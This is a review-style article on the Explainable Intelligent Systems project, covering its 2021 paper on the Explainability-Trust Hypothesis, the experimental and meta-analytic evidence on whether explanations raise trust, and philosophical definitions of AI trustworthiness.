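# Trust, trustworthiness and explainability of AI in the work of the Explainable Intelligent Systems project

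## The project and the distinction between trust and trustworthiness

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to the people who use them, build them or live with their decisions. A common argument for XAI is that people are wary of systems whose workings they cannot follow, so explanations should lead them to trust those systems. Explainable Intelligent Systems (EIS), a German research project that ran from 2019 to 2024, examined this and several other arguments for explainability. In *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (2021), Kästner, Langer and four other project members concluded that the research of the time did not support the argument about trust. They advised designers to aim first for systems that deserve trust, and held that explanations can help considerably with this.

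### The project

The idea for the project came out of "Ethics for Nerds", a lecture course that the computer scientist Holger Hermanns first offered at Saarland University in 2016. He had developed it with Kevin Baum and Sarah Sterz, who are both philosophers as well as computer scientists. In *How does artificial intelligence make decisions?*, the university's press release on the project, Baum said that explainability seemed to matter for a range of demands that society makes on AI. Nobody had settled why that connection should hold, or whether XAI methods could deliver what people expected of them.

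The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, paid for the project in two steps. Its record *Explainable Intelligent Systems (EIS)* lists a planning grant of 149,900 euros for April to December 2019. The full grant was 1,859,990 euros for May 2021 to May 2024, by the foundation's figures. This grant was part of a funding round in which eight research alliances shared about 12 million euros, according to TU Dortmund University's *New Collaborative Project on AI Decisions*. Saarland University and TU Dortmund were the original sites. The University of Bayreuth, where the project's leader Lena Kästner became a professor, joined later.

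The project's members came from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology. Their goal, according to the Explainable Intelligent Systems website, was a "context-sensitive framework for explainability", because they expected that an explanation that works in one case may fail in another. The group was already working on trust in 2019, when it held a panel on the trustworthiness of "artificial experts" at conferences in Rome, Bochum and Athens. The project's *Activities* page also lists a talk called "Reasonable Trust Requires Rationalizing Explanations", whose title makes explanation a condition of reasonable trust.

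The 2021 paper has six authors, who cover all four of the project's disciplines except law. According to the project's *Our team* page, Kästner works on the philosophy of mind and of science and has a background in cognitive science and neuroscience. Astrid Schomäcker, the project's coordinator, is also a philosopher, and Timo Speith and Sarah Sterz have degrees in both philosophy and computer science. Markus Langer and Veronika Lazar are industrial and organisational psychologists. Lazar and Schomäcker were new that spring, when Explainable Intelligent Systems (2021) introduced them at the start of the full grant. The psychologists' expertise is relevant because the paper's case against the popular argument rests on psychological experiments.

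### Why trust is an awkward requirement

Kästner and colleagues wrote their seven-page refereed paper for a workshop on requirements engineering, the part of software development in which engineers find out what a system's stakeholders need, write it down, and later check whether the finished system provides it. A stakeholder is anyone who uses, builds, checks or regulates a system, or whom it affects. Some requirements state what the system must do, such as rank applicants in the case of hiring software. "Non-functional" requirements set a quality the system must have, or a limit it must respect, while it does this. Speed and security are the usual examples.

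Trust seems an obvious entry on such a list, and the international software quality model of 2011 already counted it as part of user satisfaction. But an engineer who writes "users must trust the system" has to say how anyone will check this, and trust is vague and hard to measure. By 2021 psychologists had some thirty different scales for it. Explainability seemed more tractable, because a team can build an explanation feature and then test whether people understand the explanations. Part of its appeal was therefore that it could stand in for trust, with engineers specifying the explanations and expecting trust to follow.

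People in and around EIS had helped to put explainability on the list. In *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement*, Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019) observed that people who demand explainability often don't make clear what they are demanding, and they hoped for an eventual certification process. They proposed a form for explainability requirements that specifies the system, the target group, the context, the thing to be explained and the relevant aspect of it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) treats this proposal as the start of this line of research.

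Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, thought this still left too much open about what needs explaining. After reviewing 229 papers and discussing the results with philosophers and psychologists, they defined a system as explainable with respect to some aspect, for a given addressee in a given context, if and only if some "explainer" gives the addressee information that enables them to understand that aspect. On this definition, a credit-scoring program can be explainable to its developers but not to the applicants it rejects. The definition also makes understanding the criterion for success, which Chazette and colleagues considered an advantage because questionnaires and usability tests can measure understanding.

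Explainability, the proposed stand-in for trust, has also been hard to specify in practice. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* found no standard way of eliciting explainability requirements from end users. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026) still describes explainability as hard to specify precisely, because a usable requirement has to state who needs the explanation, in what form and detail, and how to verify the result. An engineer who writes "explainable" in place of "trusted" replaces one difficult requirement with another that is probably somewhat easier. If the aim is trust, this is worth doing only if explanations lead to trust.

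### Trust without trustworthiness, and the reverse

Trust here is an attitude, a person's willingness to be vulnerable to what a system does. Reliance is the behaviour of following a system's output. Trust and reliance usually occur together, but a clerk whose employer requires her to follow a program's recommendations relies on it whether or not she trusts it. Trustworthiness is a property of the system. A system is trustworthy for a particular stakeholder in a particular context if it has the properties needed to warrant trust. Kästner and colleagues also define this condition formally. Explainability is a system's capacity to give a stakeholder information that helps them understand the system or its outputs.

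Trust belongs to the person and trustworthiness to the system, so either can occur without the other. Kästner and colleagues give the example of a judge who trusts software that estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again. The software is racist, so the judge's trust is unwarranted. Their other example is an elderly driver who distrusts a navigation system even though it is reliable. This is a case of failed trust.

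The two cases need different remedies. Making the judge more suspicious would help, but the courtroom would still be using a racist system, which somebody needs to repair or remove. The car's routing needs no repair, so the remedy is to show the driver what the system can do. If the requirement were simply that "users must trust the system", the courtroom would wrongly count as a success and the car as a failure.

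Kästner and colleagues warned requirements engineers not to confuse trust with trustworthiness. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023) does not obviously keep the two apart. Its new model of software quality in use includes "trustworthiness", which, according to the summary in arc42's *ISO/IEC 25019*, means how confident the people concerned are that the system does what they expect of it, and does so "in a verifiable way". Confidence is an attitude, though the reference to verification ties the definition partly to the system itself. A judge who felt sure that the risk scores were accurate and open to checking could still rate the racist system as highly trustworthy.

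### How an explanation is supposed to help

The project's general account of what explanations are for appeared earlier in 2021. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, start from "desiderata", their word for the interests, goals, expectations, needs and demands that stakeholders have regarding a system. From more than a hundred publications they collected 29 of these and matched them to five classes of stakeholder:

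- users, who want among other things a usable system and a way to calibrate their trust in it;
- developers, who want to verify that the system works as intended;
- affected parties, such as patients or loan applicants, who want fair and ethical treatment;
- deployers, who decide where a system goes into service and want people to accept it;
- regulators, who want trustworthy systems and someone to hold accountable for mistakes.

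Most of the publications merely asserted that XAI would satisfy these wishes. Few had tested it.

The model starts with an "explainability approach", which is any method for extracting explanatory information from a system and presenting it to someone. Engaging with that information improves the stakeholder's understanding of the system, which in turn affects how far their desiderata are satisfied. If they remain unsatisfied, that result influences the choice of approach. Context affects both how much understanding the information produces and how much understanding is enough. A doctor under time pressure will take in less of the same explanation, and a person deciding about a prison sentence needs more understanding than a person choosing a film. The stakeholder's background also matters, since technical detail that helps an expert developer can confuse a novice.

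Everything in this chain depends on people understanding the system. A soothing message that doesn't improve their understanding might well raise their trust, but not in the way Langer and colleagues describe.

They also distinguish two ways of satisfying a desideratum, and the difference matters for trust. A desideratum is "substantially" satisfied when the system has the desired property, for instance when a hiring system is fair. It is "epistemically" satisfied when the stakeholder is in a position to tell whether the system has that property. Explanations are good at providing epistemic satisfaction. They can show a regulator that a hiring system is biased, but the system becomes no fairer until somebody acts on the discovery.

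People can become better at judging how far to trust a system while coming to trust it less. Someone who knows little about a system is likely to be unaware of its weak spots, such as noisy input data or unusually complex surroundings, and so may trust it too readily. Learning about those weak spots improves their judgment but may lower their trust. Langer and colleagues conclude that, in cases of this general kind, if people have reached an adequate understanding and the desideratum is still not substantially satisfied, explanations probably cannot satisfy it directly. By that rule, a company should not expect honest explanations to increase trust in a mediocre product.

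### The Explainability-Trust Hypothesis

Kästner and colleagues call the popular argument the Explainability-Trust Hypothesis, the claim that explainability is a suitable means for facilitating a stakeholder's trust in a system. Versions of it in the XAI literature range from flat assertion to cautious suggestion, and the project's own output includes both. In the press release from Saarland University, Kästner said that "only if we understand why such systems make certain decisions can we trust them". Langer and colleagues wrote more cautiously that explainability approaches "have the potential to provide means" for users to calibrate their trust.

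Both statements differ slightly from the hypothesis, which is that explainability promotes trust as such. Kästner's sentence makes understanding necessary for trust. This is false if trust is simply an attitude, since people, including the judge, trust plenty of machinery they do not understand. The sentence is far more plausible as a claim about trust that a person has good grounds for. Calibration means fitting trust to what the system deserves, which sometimes means lowering it. Because the hypothesis predicts an effect on trust itself, psychologists can test it, and by 2021 their results were mixed.

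The claim that explainability is a "suitable means" of fostering trust is vague, and a single experiment in which explanations had no effect would not refute it, since a means can be suitable without working every time. For requirements engineers, what matters is whether the effect is dependable enough to plan around. The catalogue that Chazette and colleagues compiled of 57 system qualities that explainability may affect already gave some reason to doubt that it is. They recorded only positive effects on trustworthiness. For stakeholder trust, the literature reported both positive and negative effects, although the requirements engineers they consulted expected only positive ones.

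Kästner and colleagues distinguish two motives for wanting people to trust a system, one of which is commercial. People buy and keep using products they trust, and for that purpose it makes little difference, at least for a while, whether the products deserve it. Explanations can serve this motive quite well. Chazette and colleagues list persuasiveness and customer loyalty among the things that explanations can increase. They also report that explanations sometimes lead users to agree with a system's incorrect suggestions, which a seller has no immediate reason to object to.

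The other motive is to see reliable technology get the trust it deserves. Langer and colleagues write that deployers most fear that people will reject a system that works properly, so that it is never used. The elderly driver is a small example of this. Someone with this motive wants people to trust a system only if it is trustworthy, so the system's quality has to come first. Kästner and colleagues ideally want both a trustworthy system and stakeholders who trust it, but they tell engineers to work primarily on trustworthiness. If users still hold back, a good tool goes unused, whereas a team that pursues trust first may lead people to rely on an untrustworthy system, like the judge's software in court.

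## Whether explanations raise trust

Kästner and colleagues compared the Explainability-Trust Hypothesis with published results from other researchers, some of them members of the project, and ran no experiment of their own. Two of the studies they cited had found that explanations can increase trust. The others had found no effect, both good and bad effects, or a loss of trust. Five of these less favourable studies illustrate the evidence against the hypothesis in 2021, but only two of the five measured trust.

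### Two experiments on trust

In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) studied a real online course in which learners graded one another's essays. An algorithm then adjusted the grades to correct for graders who were too harsh, too lenient or inaccurate. Kizilcec randomly assigned 103 learners to three levels of transparency. The first group saw only the final grade, the second also read a short explanation of how the algorithm adjusts grades, and the third received that explanation along with the raw grades and the adjustments.

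On average, transparency made no difference to learners' trust. It affected only those whose grade was more than two points below the one they had given themselves. On a scale from 0 to 6, their trust averaged 3.02 if they saw the grade alone, 3.72 if they also read about the procedure, and 2.77 if they saw the raw grades as well. Kästner and colleagues correctly cite the experiment for its finding that too much information eroded trust, but it also found that a moderate amount restored the trust learners had lost after a bad grade.

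The trust score is questionable. It averages learners' answers to four questions about how well they understood the grading, how fair it was, how accurate it was, and how far they trusted their peers to grade them fairly. Only the last question mentions trust, and it concerns the other learners, not the algorithm. Since the score includes understanding, a clear explanation could raise it even if a learner trusted the system no more than before.

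Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, measured trust with a proper 19-item questionnaire. Participants marked offensive tweets, first alone and then with the help of a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some participants saw only its classifications. Others also saw four highlighted words in each tweet, which were either the words that had determined the classification or, as a sham explanation, words picked at random. The 286 valid participants were split into nine groups of about 32.

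Accuracy had the largest effect on trust, and explanations did not raise it in any condition. For the best classifier, average trust was 3.0 out of 5 without an explanation and 2.7 with either genuine or random highlights. For the middling classifier, it was 2.6 without an explanation, 2.6 with genuine highlights and 2.2 with random ones. Participants had little trust in the classifier that was nearly always wrong, regardless of the explanation.

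Papenmeier and colleagues also counted how often people abandoned a correct judgment to follow a classifier's wrong verdict. With the best classifier, this happened in 36% of the possible cases when people saw genuine highlights and in 6% when they saw none. So harmful reliance was higher in the group that reported less trust. The measure is noisy, because the classifier was so accurate that each participant had only about one chance to be misled.

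### Fairness as a stand-in for trust

The other three studies came from psychologists in and around the project and measured perceived fairness or justice. Langer, König and Fitili (2017), in *Information as a double-edged sword*, showed 120 students a video of a job interview conducted by an animated virtual character. Half of the students had first read what the program analyses, such as facial expressions, gestures and voice, and why this is supposed to be useful. These students felt better informed and more openly treated. Their fairness ratings were slightly higher, at about 3.1 against 2.8 out of 5, but the difference could be due to chance. They did not find the company more attractive than the other students did. Feeling informed and openly treated made it more appealing, but the information also had a separate negative effect that cancelled this out.

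Those students had read what the program does and why in a single text, so the study could not show which part put them off. *Spare me the details* (Langer, Baum and colleagues, 2021) separated the two parts, using the same video and 124 students. Average fairness ratings were 2.72 with no extra information, 2.31 when students read only what the program analyses, 3.00 when they read only why the company uses it, and 2.81 with both. The list of what the program analyses also made the interview feel creepier and increased worries about privacy. This is a problem for the hypothesis, because that list most resembles an explanation of how the system works. The "why" text was closer to a sales pitch and mentioned, for instance, studies in which applicants preferred to talk to a virtual character.

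In *What to expect from opening up 'black boxes'?*, Schlicker, Langer and colleagues (2021) asked 209 healthcare professionals to imagine that a human or an automated scheduler had refused their request for time off. Some received no explanation. Others received one based on equality (roughly, the same treatment for everyone) or equity (roughly, treatment according to what each person is due). The study distinguished several kinds of perceived justice. *The Role of XAI in the Comparison of Human and Automated Agents*, by Schlicker and Langer, lists these as the fairness of outcomes, the fairness of procedures, transparency, and interpersonal treatment. Leaving out the explanation lowered the transparency rating only when the scheduler was human. Perhaps people expect reasons from a manager but not from a program.

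Kästner and colleagues infer from such results that explanations may not raise trust either, because perceived justice usually goes together with trust. The inference is weak. In *Information as a double-edged sword*, students who felt openly treated also tended to find the company more attractive, yet the information made them feel more openly treated without making the company more attractive to them. Explanations could likewise raise trust without raising perceived fairness. The two interview studies also gave people advance notice about a system and did not explain any particular decision, whereas much of the XAI literature is about explaining decisions.

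That leaves two experiments on trust, one of them with a doubtful measure. They are enough to support the paper's conclusion that nobody should assume the hypothesis "in its generality", but not to show that explanations usually fail to raise trust.

### Three ways an explanation can fail

Kästner and colleagues did not find the mixed results surprising, and gave three reasons why an explanation might leave trust unchanged or reduce it.

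Explanations may fail to raise trust because it is already as high as it can go. A driver who fully trusts a navigation system cannot trust it more after reading why it chose the motorway. Kästner and colleagues point to research in which some people trusted automation very highly from the start. But this does little to explain the experiments above, where participants had plenty of room to trust more. The highest average in Papenmeier's study was 3.0 out of 5, and Kizilcec's learners averaged 3.55 out of 6.

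An explanation may also lower trust by revealing a fault. Suppose the judge using the racist software gets an explanation showing that a defendant's race raised the risk score. The judge should then trust the software less, and defendants are safer once the judge no longer trusts it. Yet an experimenter who measured only the judge's trust would have to conclude that the explanation had failed.

In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) survey how researchers study trust in this field. They write that explanations can help people recognise both correct and wrong outputs, but that work on XAI tends to stress the first use and neglect the second. Judging whether a change in trust is good or bad requires knowing how good the system is, which a trust questionnaire alone does not measure.

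The fall in trust that Papenmeier and colleagues observed is harder to judge. Lower trust looks like a mistake for their best classifier, which was 97% accurate, but the genuine highlights showed that it relied on statistical associations between words and labels. These often don't match a human's reasons for calling a tweet offensive, so a user could reasonably suspect that the classifier might misclassify unfamiliar texts. The random highlights carried no information about the classifier, yet they led participants to trust the middling classifier less. The three reasons do not quite cover the possibility that a bad explanation lowers trust in this way.

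The remaining reason is that people may be unable to understand or use an explanation, as when a rejected loan applicant receives a table of numerical weights. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, reviewed 172 papers that discuss trust in relation to principles of AI ethics, and 108 of them discussed it under transparency and explainability. Many of these assumed that explanations build trust, but most did not examine whether users could fully understand them. Learners in Kizilcec's most detailed condition may have had this difficulty. They saw all the raw grades and reported understanding the system less well than those who read only about the procedure. Kizilcec also offers another interpretation, that the extra figures drew attention back to the disappointing grade.

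Visser and colleagues point out that most studies treat distrust as the low end of a trust scale. Some psychologists think the two are separate, so that a person can have a good deal of both, as when someone uses a system willingly but checks its work. Visser and colleagues favour this view but concede that few researchers have tested it. If it is right, an explanation that taught people where to be suspicious might help them a lot without changing their trust score. Visser and colleagues also note that "trust" may refer to a single decision, to a type of system or to AI in general, so two experiments can have conflicting results because they measured trust in different things.

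### An average over 90 studies

The 2021 paper suggested starting to resolve this with a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) is such a study. It covers 90 studies selected from 1,305 records and estimated an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218).

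A correlation of 0 means there is no linear relation, and 1 means there is a perfect one. Squaring the correlation of 0.196 gives about 0.04, so differences in explainability account for roughly 4% of the differences in trust. Other factors account for the remaining 96%, and Papenmeier's results suggest that these include the system's accuracy.

The narrow confidence interval describes only the average correlation. Atf and Lewis used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true correlation varies from study to study and estimates the middle of that spread. Their I-squared is 78%, which means that about four fifths of the variation among the results reflects real differences between the studies and the rest is sampling error. A rough calculation from these figures, which treats all 90 studies as equally precise, puts the true correlation in most settings between 0 and 0.4. A designer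 therefore cannot tell from the average whether explanations would matter noticeably or hardly at all for a particular product.

A correlation between explainability and trust does not show that adding an explanation causes trust. People who already trust a system may rate its explanations more generously, and a careful company may produce both better explanations and a better product. Atf and Lewis write that explainability "contributes to building trust", but a pooled correlation cannot establish this.

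Their paper is also inconsistent. It calls the same effect both "moderate" and "weak", and "weak" is closer to the usual conventions. It once gives the correlation as 0.194, with a different interval. The 90 studies include 30 qualitative ones, although the selection rules exclude such studies. It is also unclear how interviews or open comments could yield a correlation. The estimate is best taken as a sign that the average relation is positive and small.

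Even so, experiments as small as the older ones would often miss a correlation of 0.196. For two equal groups, that corresponds to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, which takes roughly 100 people per group to detect reliably. Kizilcec and Papenmeier had between 30 and 40 per group, so their null results are weaker evidence against a small positive effect than they seemed in 2021. The drops in trust that Papenmeier and colleagues found are harder to attribute to small groups.

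### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments are more favourable to the hypothesis. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at visual explanations of an AI system's decisions, with or without an accompanying text by a large language model. The text raised average trust from 3.76 to 4.01 out of 5. Nearly all of this increase was associated with people feeling that they understood the system better, which fits the path from explanation through understanding in the project's general model. However, people can feel they understand a system without understanding it, and the same people rated both their trust and their understanding. Both groups saw the visual explanations, so the experiment measured the benefit of a better explanation over a plainer one.

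*Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) reports a much larger difference. Participants decided on loan applications with help from a good AI system and a worse one. Trust averaged 2.98 out of 5 without explanations, 3.51 with basic ones, 3.87 with explanations fitted to the context, and 4.22 with interactive ones. Novices responded most to the mere presence of an explanation, whereas experts adjusted their trust to the quality of each system. If larger studies confirm this pattern, explanations raise trust most among the people least able to judge whether a system is trustworthy.

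*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations for Bayesian optimisation, a method that looks for the best settings of a process by trying out a few at a time. Explanations in the form of rules, pictures and plain language all raised total scores on a trust questionnaire above a baseline without explanations. But scores for familiarity and propensity to trust also rose, even though propensity to trust is meant to capture a person's general tendency and should barely change during an experiment. Some of the gain may therefore come from people growing more comfortable with the task or the questionnaire rather than from the explanations.

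*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared giving no explanation with giving one of three kinds: scores for the importance of each input; "counterfactuals", which describe how the input would have to change for the output to change; and counterfactuals that give a range of values instead of a single point. Only the counterfactuals with ranges significantly improved both people's understanding and their "demonstrated trust", a behavioural measure closer to reliance.

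Positive results of this kind call for some caution. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), a meta-analysis of task performance rather than trust, found larger gains in studies with a higher risk of bias. Trust ratings are at least as easy to influence as task performance, since participants can often guess what the experimenter hopes to see.

The Explainability-Trust Hypothesis is false as a claim about explanations in general. Random highlights lowered trust in Papenmeier's experiment, and an honest explanation of a bad system ought to lower it. However, explanations that people can follow often raise trust somewhat, especially among novices or after a disappointing result. The evidence for this weaker claim is better than the 2021 paper's selection of studies suggests. An engineer could reasonably try out an explanation feature, but would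 have to test it with the product's users before promising that it increases trust. A successful test would not show whether the system deserves that trust.

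## What makes a system trustworthy, and what explanations add

Kästner and colleagues define trustworthiness by two conditions, one about the system and one about the person who might trust it. Their Definition 1 counts a system S as trustworthy to a stakeholder H in a context C exactly when both of these hold:

- (a) S works properly in C.
- (b) If H were to form the belief that (a) is true, that belief would be justified.

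Explanations matter mainly for clause (b), because people who understand a system may have better grounds for believing that it works.

### What the two conditions require

Clause (a) ties the system's quality to a context. Software that finds tumours in scans from one hospital's machines may miss them in scans from another's, and would then satisfy the clause only in the first hospital. "Works properly" is deliberately vague. Kästner and colleagues leave a more exact account to later research, but add that meeting every specified requirement may not be enough. Hiring software has to be just and fair to work properly, even if its specification doesn't mention fairness. Otherwise a company could make a discriminatory system trustworthy by leaving fairness out of the specification. However, two people who disagree about what fairness requires will also disagree about whether the system is trustworthy,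 and they can't use the definition to settle it.

Clause (b) is conditional, so H need not believe that the system works. It requires only that H's reasons would support the belief if H formed it. A navigation system can therefore be trustworthy to an elderly driver who distrusts it. H's present reasons have to stay fixed, because otherwise almost any working system would pass, since H might come to believe that it works by reading a convincing test report.

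The justification is "internalist", meaning it has to come from reasons available to H. If a patient picks a diagnostic app for its colour and the app happens to be excellent, the patient's belief that it works is true but unjustified.

The paper's example is a new system for detecting cancer. Its engineer understands it in detail, so it may be trustworthy to him. His friend, an oncologist, has no insight into the system, so it may not be trustworthy to her, even though it works equally well for both of them. If the engineer takes her through it and she learns that it responds to the same features of a scan that she would look for, it becomes trustworthy to her, although the software has not changed. Trustworthiness in this sense resembles affordability, which also depends on both the thing and the person. She may still refuse to use the system, and that would be failed trust.

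If the oncologist in the example knows that her friend is competent and honest, his word is a fairly good reason to believe that the system works, even though it gives her no insight into the system. Kästner and colleagues presumably mean an oncologist who has no reason of any kind to believe this, but they describe only one who lacks understanding.

Crossing the two conditions gives four cases:

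| | H has good reasons to believe that the system works | H has no such reasons |
|---|---|---|
| **The system works properly** | Trustworthy to H (the engineer, or the oncologist once she has good reasons) | Not trustworthy to H (the uninformed oncologist) |
| **The system does not work properly** | Not trustworthy, although H would be justified in believing that it works (a faulty system with a persuasive explanation) | Not trustworthy (a faulty system that H knows nothing about) |

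A faulty system with a persuasive explanation is the troubling case, because explanations simplify and can leave out the fault. Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, warn of "fairwashed" explanations, which make an unfair system look fair. Suppose the racist court software came with an explanation that listed age and previous convictions but omitted race. A judge with no sign that anything was missing might well be justified in believing the software fair, but would be wrong. The software is not trustworthy under the definition, because it fails clause (a), but the judge cannot tell it from a sound system, so somebody else has to check that clause.

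### Trusting a good system for a bad reason

The table leaves out why a person trusts a system. Suppose the oncologist has read a sound study of the cancer detector but trusts it because of an advertisement. The system works and she has good reasons to trust it, so it is trustworthy to her by Definition 1. But her trust is well placed only by a kind of luck, because she would have trusted a bad product with the same advertisement.

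Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, rule this out by looking at the cause of trust. They start from a "contract", which is what a person trusts a system to do, such as being accurate or not discriminating by race. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep that contract. Trust is warranted only if this ability causes it. The test is whether the person's trust would change if someone made the system better or worse at keeping the contract.

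Their example is a well-designed interface. Good interfaces and good models often go together, because a well-funded team can afford both. But a user who trusts a model because of its interface would still trust it if its predictions got worse, so the trust is unwarranted even when the model is excellent. Kästner and colleagues cite this work for the term "unwarranted trust" but use it to mean trust in a system that isn't trustworthy. The judge's trust is classified the same way under both definitions, but the oncologist's trust, which is based on an advertisement, is unwarranted only under the first.

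The causal test is useful because software changes, and trust caused by an advertisement would persist after an update that ruined the system. But as Ferrario and Loi (2022) observe in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, the test does not determine how much trust is appropriate. A physician's trust could rise and fall with a system's quality and still be too high throughout. Ferrario and Loi therefore want trust to be justified as well as warranted.

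### Why trustworthiness should come first

Kästner and colleagues give practical, moral and sustainability reasons for putting trustworthiness before trust. The practical reason is that designers have more control over trustworthiness than over trust. Their main job is to make a system work properly, and they can supply evidence for clause (b) with the product. Trust also depends on a person's general attitude to technology, experience with similar systems, friends' opinions and the company's marketing, most of which designers cannot influence.

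This argument is convincing as advice to designers, although they only partly control whether a system meets clause (b), since evidence that satisfies an engineer may mean nothing to a patient. A company also controls its marketing, so a manager could accept the argument about designers and still decide to spend the money on advertisements. Being easier to control is a reason to work on trustworthiness only if trustworthiness is worth having.

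People will either come to distrust an untrustworthy system in the long run or go on trusting it by mistake, which can be disastrous. Kästner and colleagues make the moral argument that an untrustworthy system in a courtroom is much more likely to do wrong than a trustworthy one, whether or not anyone trusts it. This holds where people must use the system regardless of their attitude. If they can ignore it, a system that nobody trusts does little harm or good. The argument is still a reason to put trustworthiness first, because the worst outcome is a bad system in wide use, but it doesn't show that trust is unimportant.

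According to the argument from sustainability, people's trust depends on their experience with a system. Trust in a poor system is likely to collapse when it fails, whereas a system that works very well may gain trust over time. How well experience corrects trust depends on whether users find out about mistakes. A driver soon notices a wrong turn, but a judge who detains a defendant because of a high risk score never learns whether that person would have reoffended, so trust in bad risk-scoring software could last for years.

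The moral argument and the sustainability argument both mainly support clause (a). Racist software harms defendants regardless of what the judge has reason to believe about it. The two arguments therefore support building systems that work, but explanations need a separate justification.

### From explanation to justified belief

Kästner and colleagues argue that a sufficient understanding of a system will often help people to be justified in their beliefs about how well it works, and that accurate explanations can help people to gain this understanding. Explanations can therefore help to provide the justification that clause (b) requires. If the system does work properly, it then becomes trustworthy to people to whom it was not trustworthy before.

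They call this a theoretical point, not an empirical one. Psychologists can find out whether an oncologist believes a system works and whether she feels justified in believing it, but they can't find out by surveying oncologists whether she would be justified. That is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justification. Experiments in which explanations failed to raise trust are therefore not evidence against the argument.

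This is right about the step from understanding to justification, but the step from explanation to understanding is empirical. Experimenters can test whether a table of weights helps anyone understand a classifier. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, cites several studies in which people who saw counterfactuals or scores for the importance of each input were no better at tasks such as predicting a system's output for new cases. The 2026 experiment on counterfactuals with ranges was more encouraging. Still, an engineer cannot assume that an explanation feature satisfies clause (b) just because its explanations are accurate.

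An accurate explanation can even weaken a person's justification for believing that a system works. Suppose the oncologist believes that the cancer detector works because of its excellent test results, and then learns that it responds to parts of the scan that she considers irrelevant. She now has weaker grounds for her belief. This is helpful if the system is faulty. But the system may have picked up a real sign of cancer that doctors have overlooked, in which case the explanation has made a working system less trustworthy to her.

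Kästner and colleagues leave open which explanations can justify belief, and under what conditions, but they expect the answer to vary with the stakeholder and the situation. Jacovi and colleagues supply part of an answer, arguing that users gain trust from a system's reasoning only if they understand how it really reasons and this matches their prior idea of good reasoning. A layperson who doesn't know how to recognise a tumour may be able to follow a small decision tree for detecting one, but cannot tell whether the tree is sensible. An explanation of the cancer detector may therefore help the oncologist, who has the expertise to judge it, but not her patients.

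### Justification without explanation

The patients could look at the system's record instead. If it has been right in thousands of varied cases, they have good reason to believe it works, even if they know nothing about how. Jacovi and colleagues call this "extrinsic" trust and compare it to trusting a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. Its sources include test results, performance in actual use and the opinion of an expert, such as the oncologist's friend. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed a similar idea into a theory of computer simulations called "computational reliabilism", which Durán and Karin Jongsma later applied to medical AI. As Buijsman describes it, researchers are justified in believing an AI system's results if the process that produces them is reliable, even if the system remains opaque.

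Internalism does not seem to protect Definition 1 from this objection. Reliabilism is usually "externalist", meaning that a reliable process can justify a belief even if the believer has no idea that the process is reliable. But Ferrario and Loi point out that tested reliability ought to satisfy internalists too, because someone who knows the test results has a reason for the belief. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that to act responsibly, people must assess a system's trustworthiness rather than just assume its results are correct, since errors can have serious moral and legal consequences. The paper calls computational reliabilism a good but unsatisfactory starting point for this assessment. The duty to assess a system is a good argument for clause (b), but it doesn't show that the assessment has to include an explanation.

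The philosopher Sam Baron reaches a similar conclusion about trust in an interview for the Australian radio programme *AI, reliability and trust* (ABC, 2025). He imagines finding an alien device in a field that is very good at recommending recipes. Nobody can explain how it works, even in principle, but after it has recommended enough good meals, it seems reasonable to rely on it.

Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, accepts that some kinds of trust plausibly require explanation. Trusting a friend to look after the cat may involve expecting the friend to act out of goodwill, which requires understanding the friend's reasons for acting. Baron thinks it a mistake to trust AI systems in this way, because present systems have no goodwill. On Baron's view, weaker kinds of trust suit AI, such as using a system without constantly questioning it, and a good record is enough for these.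 Ning Fan disagrees and holds that AI systems are not proper objects of trust because they are opaque. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows.

The recipe device is an easy case because a bad recipe does little damage and the cook notices at once. It is still a good counterexample to the claim that trust always requires explanation. The 2021 paper claims only that explanations are likely to help, and Baron also considers them helpful.

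### Explanations and monitoring

Ferrario and Loi doubt that explainability fosters users' trust in AI systems. They understand trust as reliance with little or no monitoring. On their account, explainability fosters trust if and only if it helps to justify the belief that a system is trustworthy and, through that belief, leads people to monitor it less. They find neither effect plausible. An explanation does not measure how often a system is right, so an explainable model with a limited test record should not be considered more reliable than an opaque one that has succeeded in many more and more varied cases. And physicians who use explanations to check suspicious outputs are monitoring the system more closely.

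They illustrate the proper use of explanations with a dermatologist who disagrees with an AI system about a skin lesion. The system is more accurate on average than physicians with this dermatologist's experience, so overruling it seems risky. An explanation then highlights the pixels that most influenced the system's diagnosis, which lie far from the lesion. The dermatologist concludes that the system is probably wrong and keeps to their own diagnosis. The explanation may have made the physician and algorithm more reliable as a pair, without making the algorithm itself more reliable. A patient who trusts this pair relies on the physician not to trust the algorithm completely.

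Jacovi and colleagues describe a credit-scoring model that is right only half the time, no better than chance. An explanation then reveals that the model is more often right about certain groups of people, so a loan officer can anticipate when to believe it. They conclude that the explanation has given the model a capability it lacked. Ferrario and Loi reply that being able to spot errors does not make an algorithm more accurate, and that only the officer's use of it can have improved.

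Their argument about monitoring depends on their definition of trust. If trust is willingness to be vulnerable to what a system does, a physician can trust a system and still check its work. A large and varied test is usually better evidence that a system works than an explanation is. This point about test records does not depend on how trust is defined, and it applies directly to clause (b).

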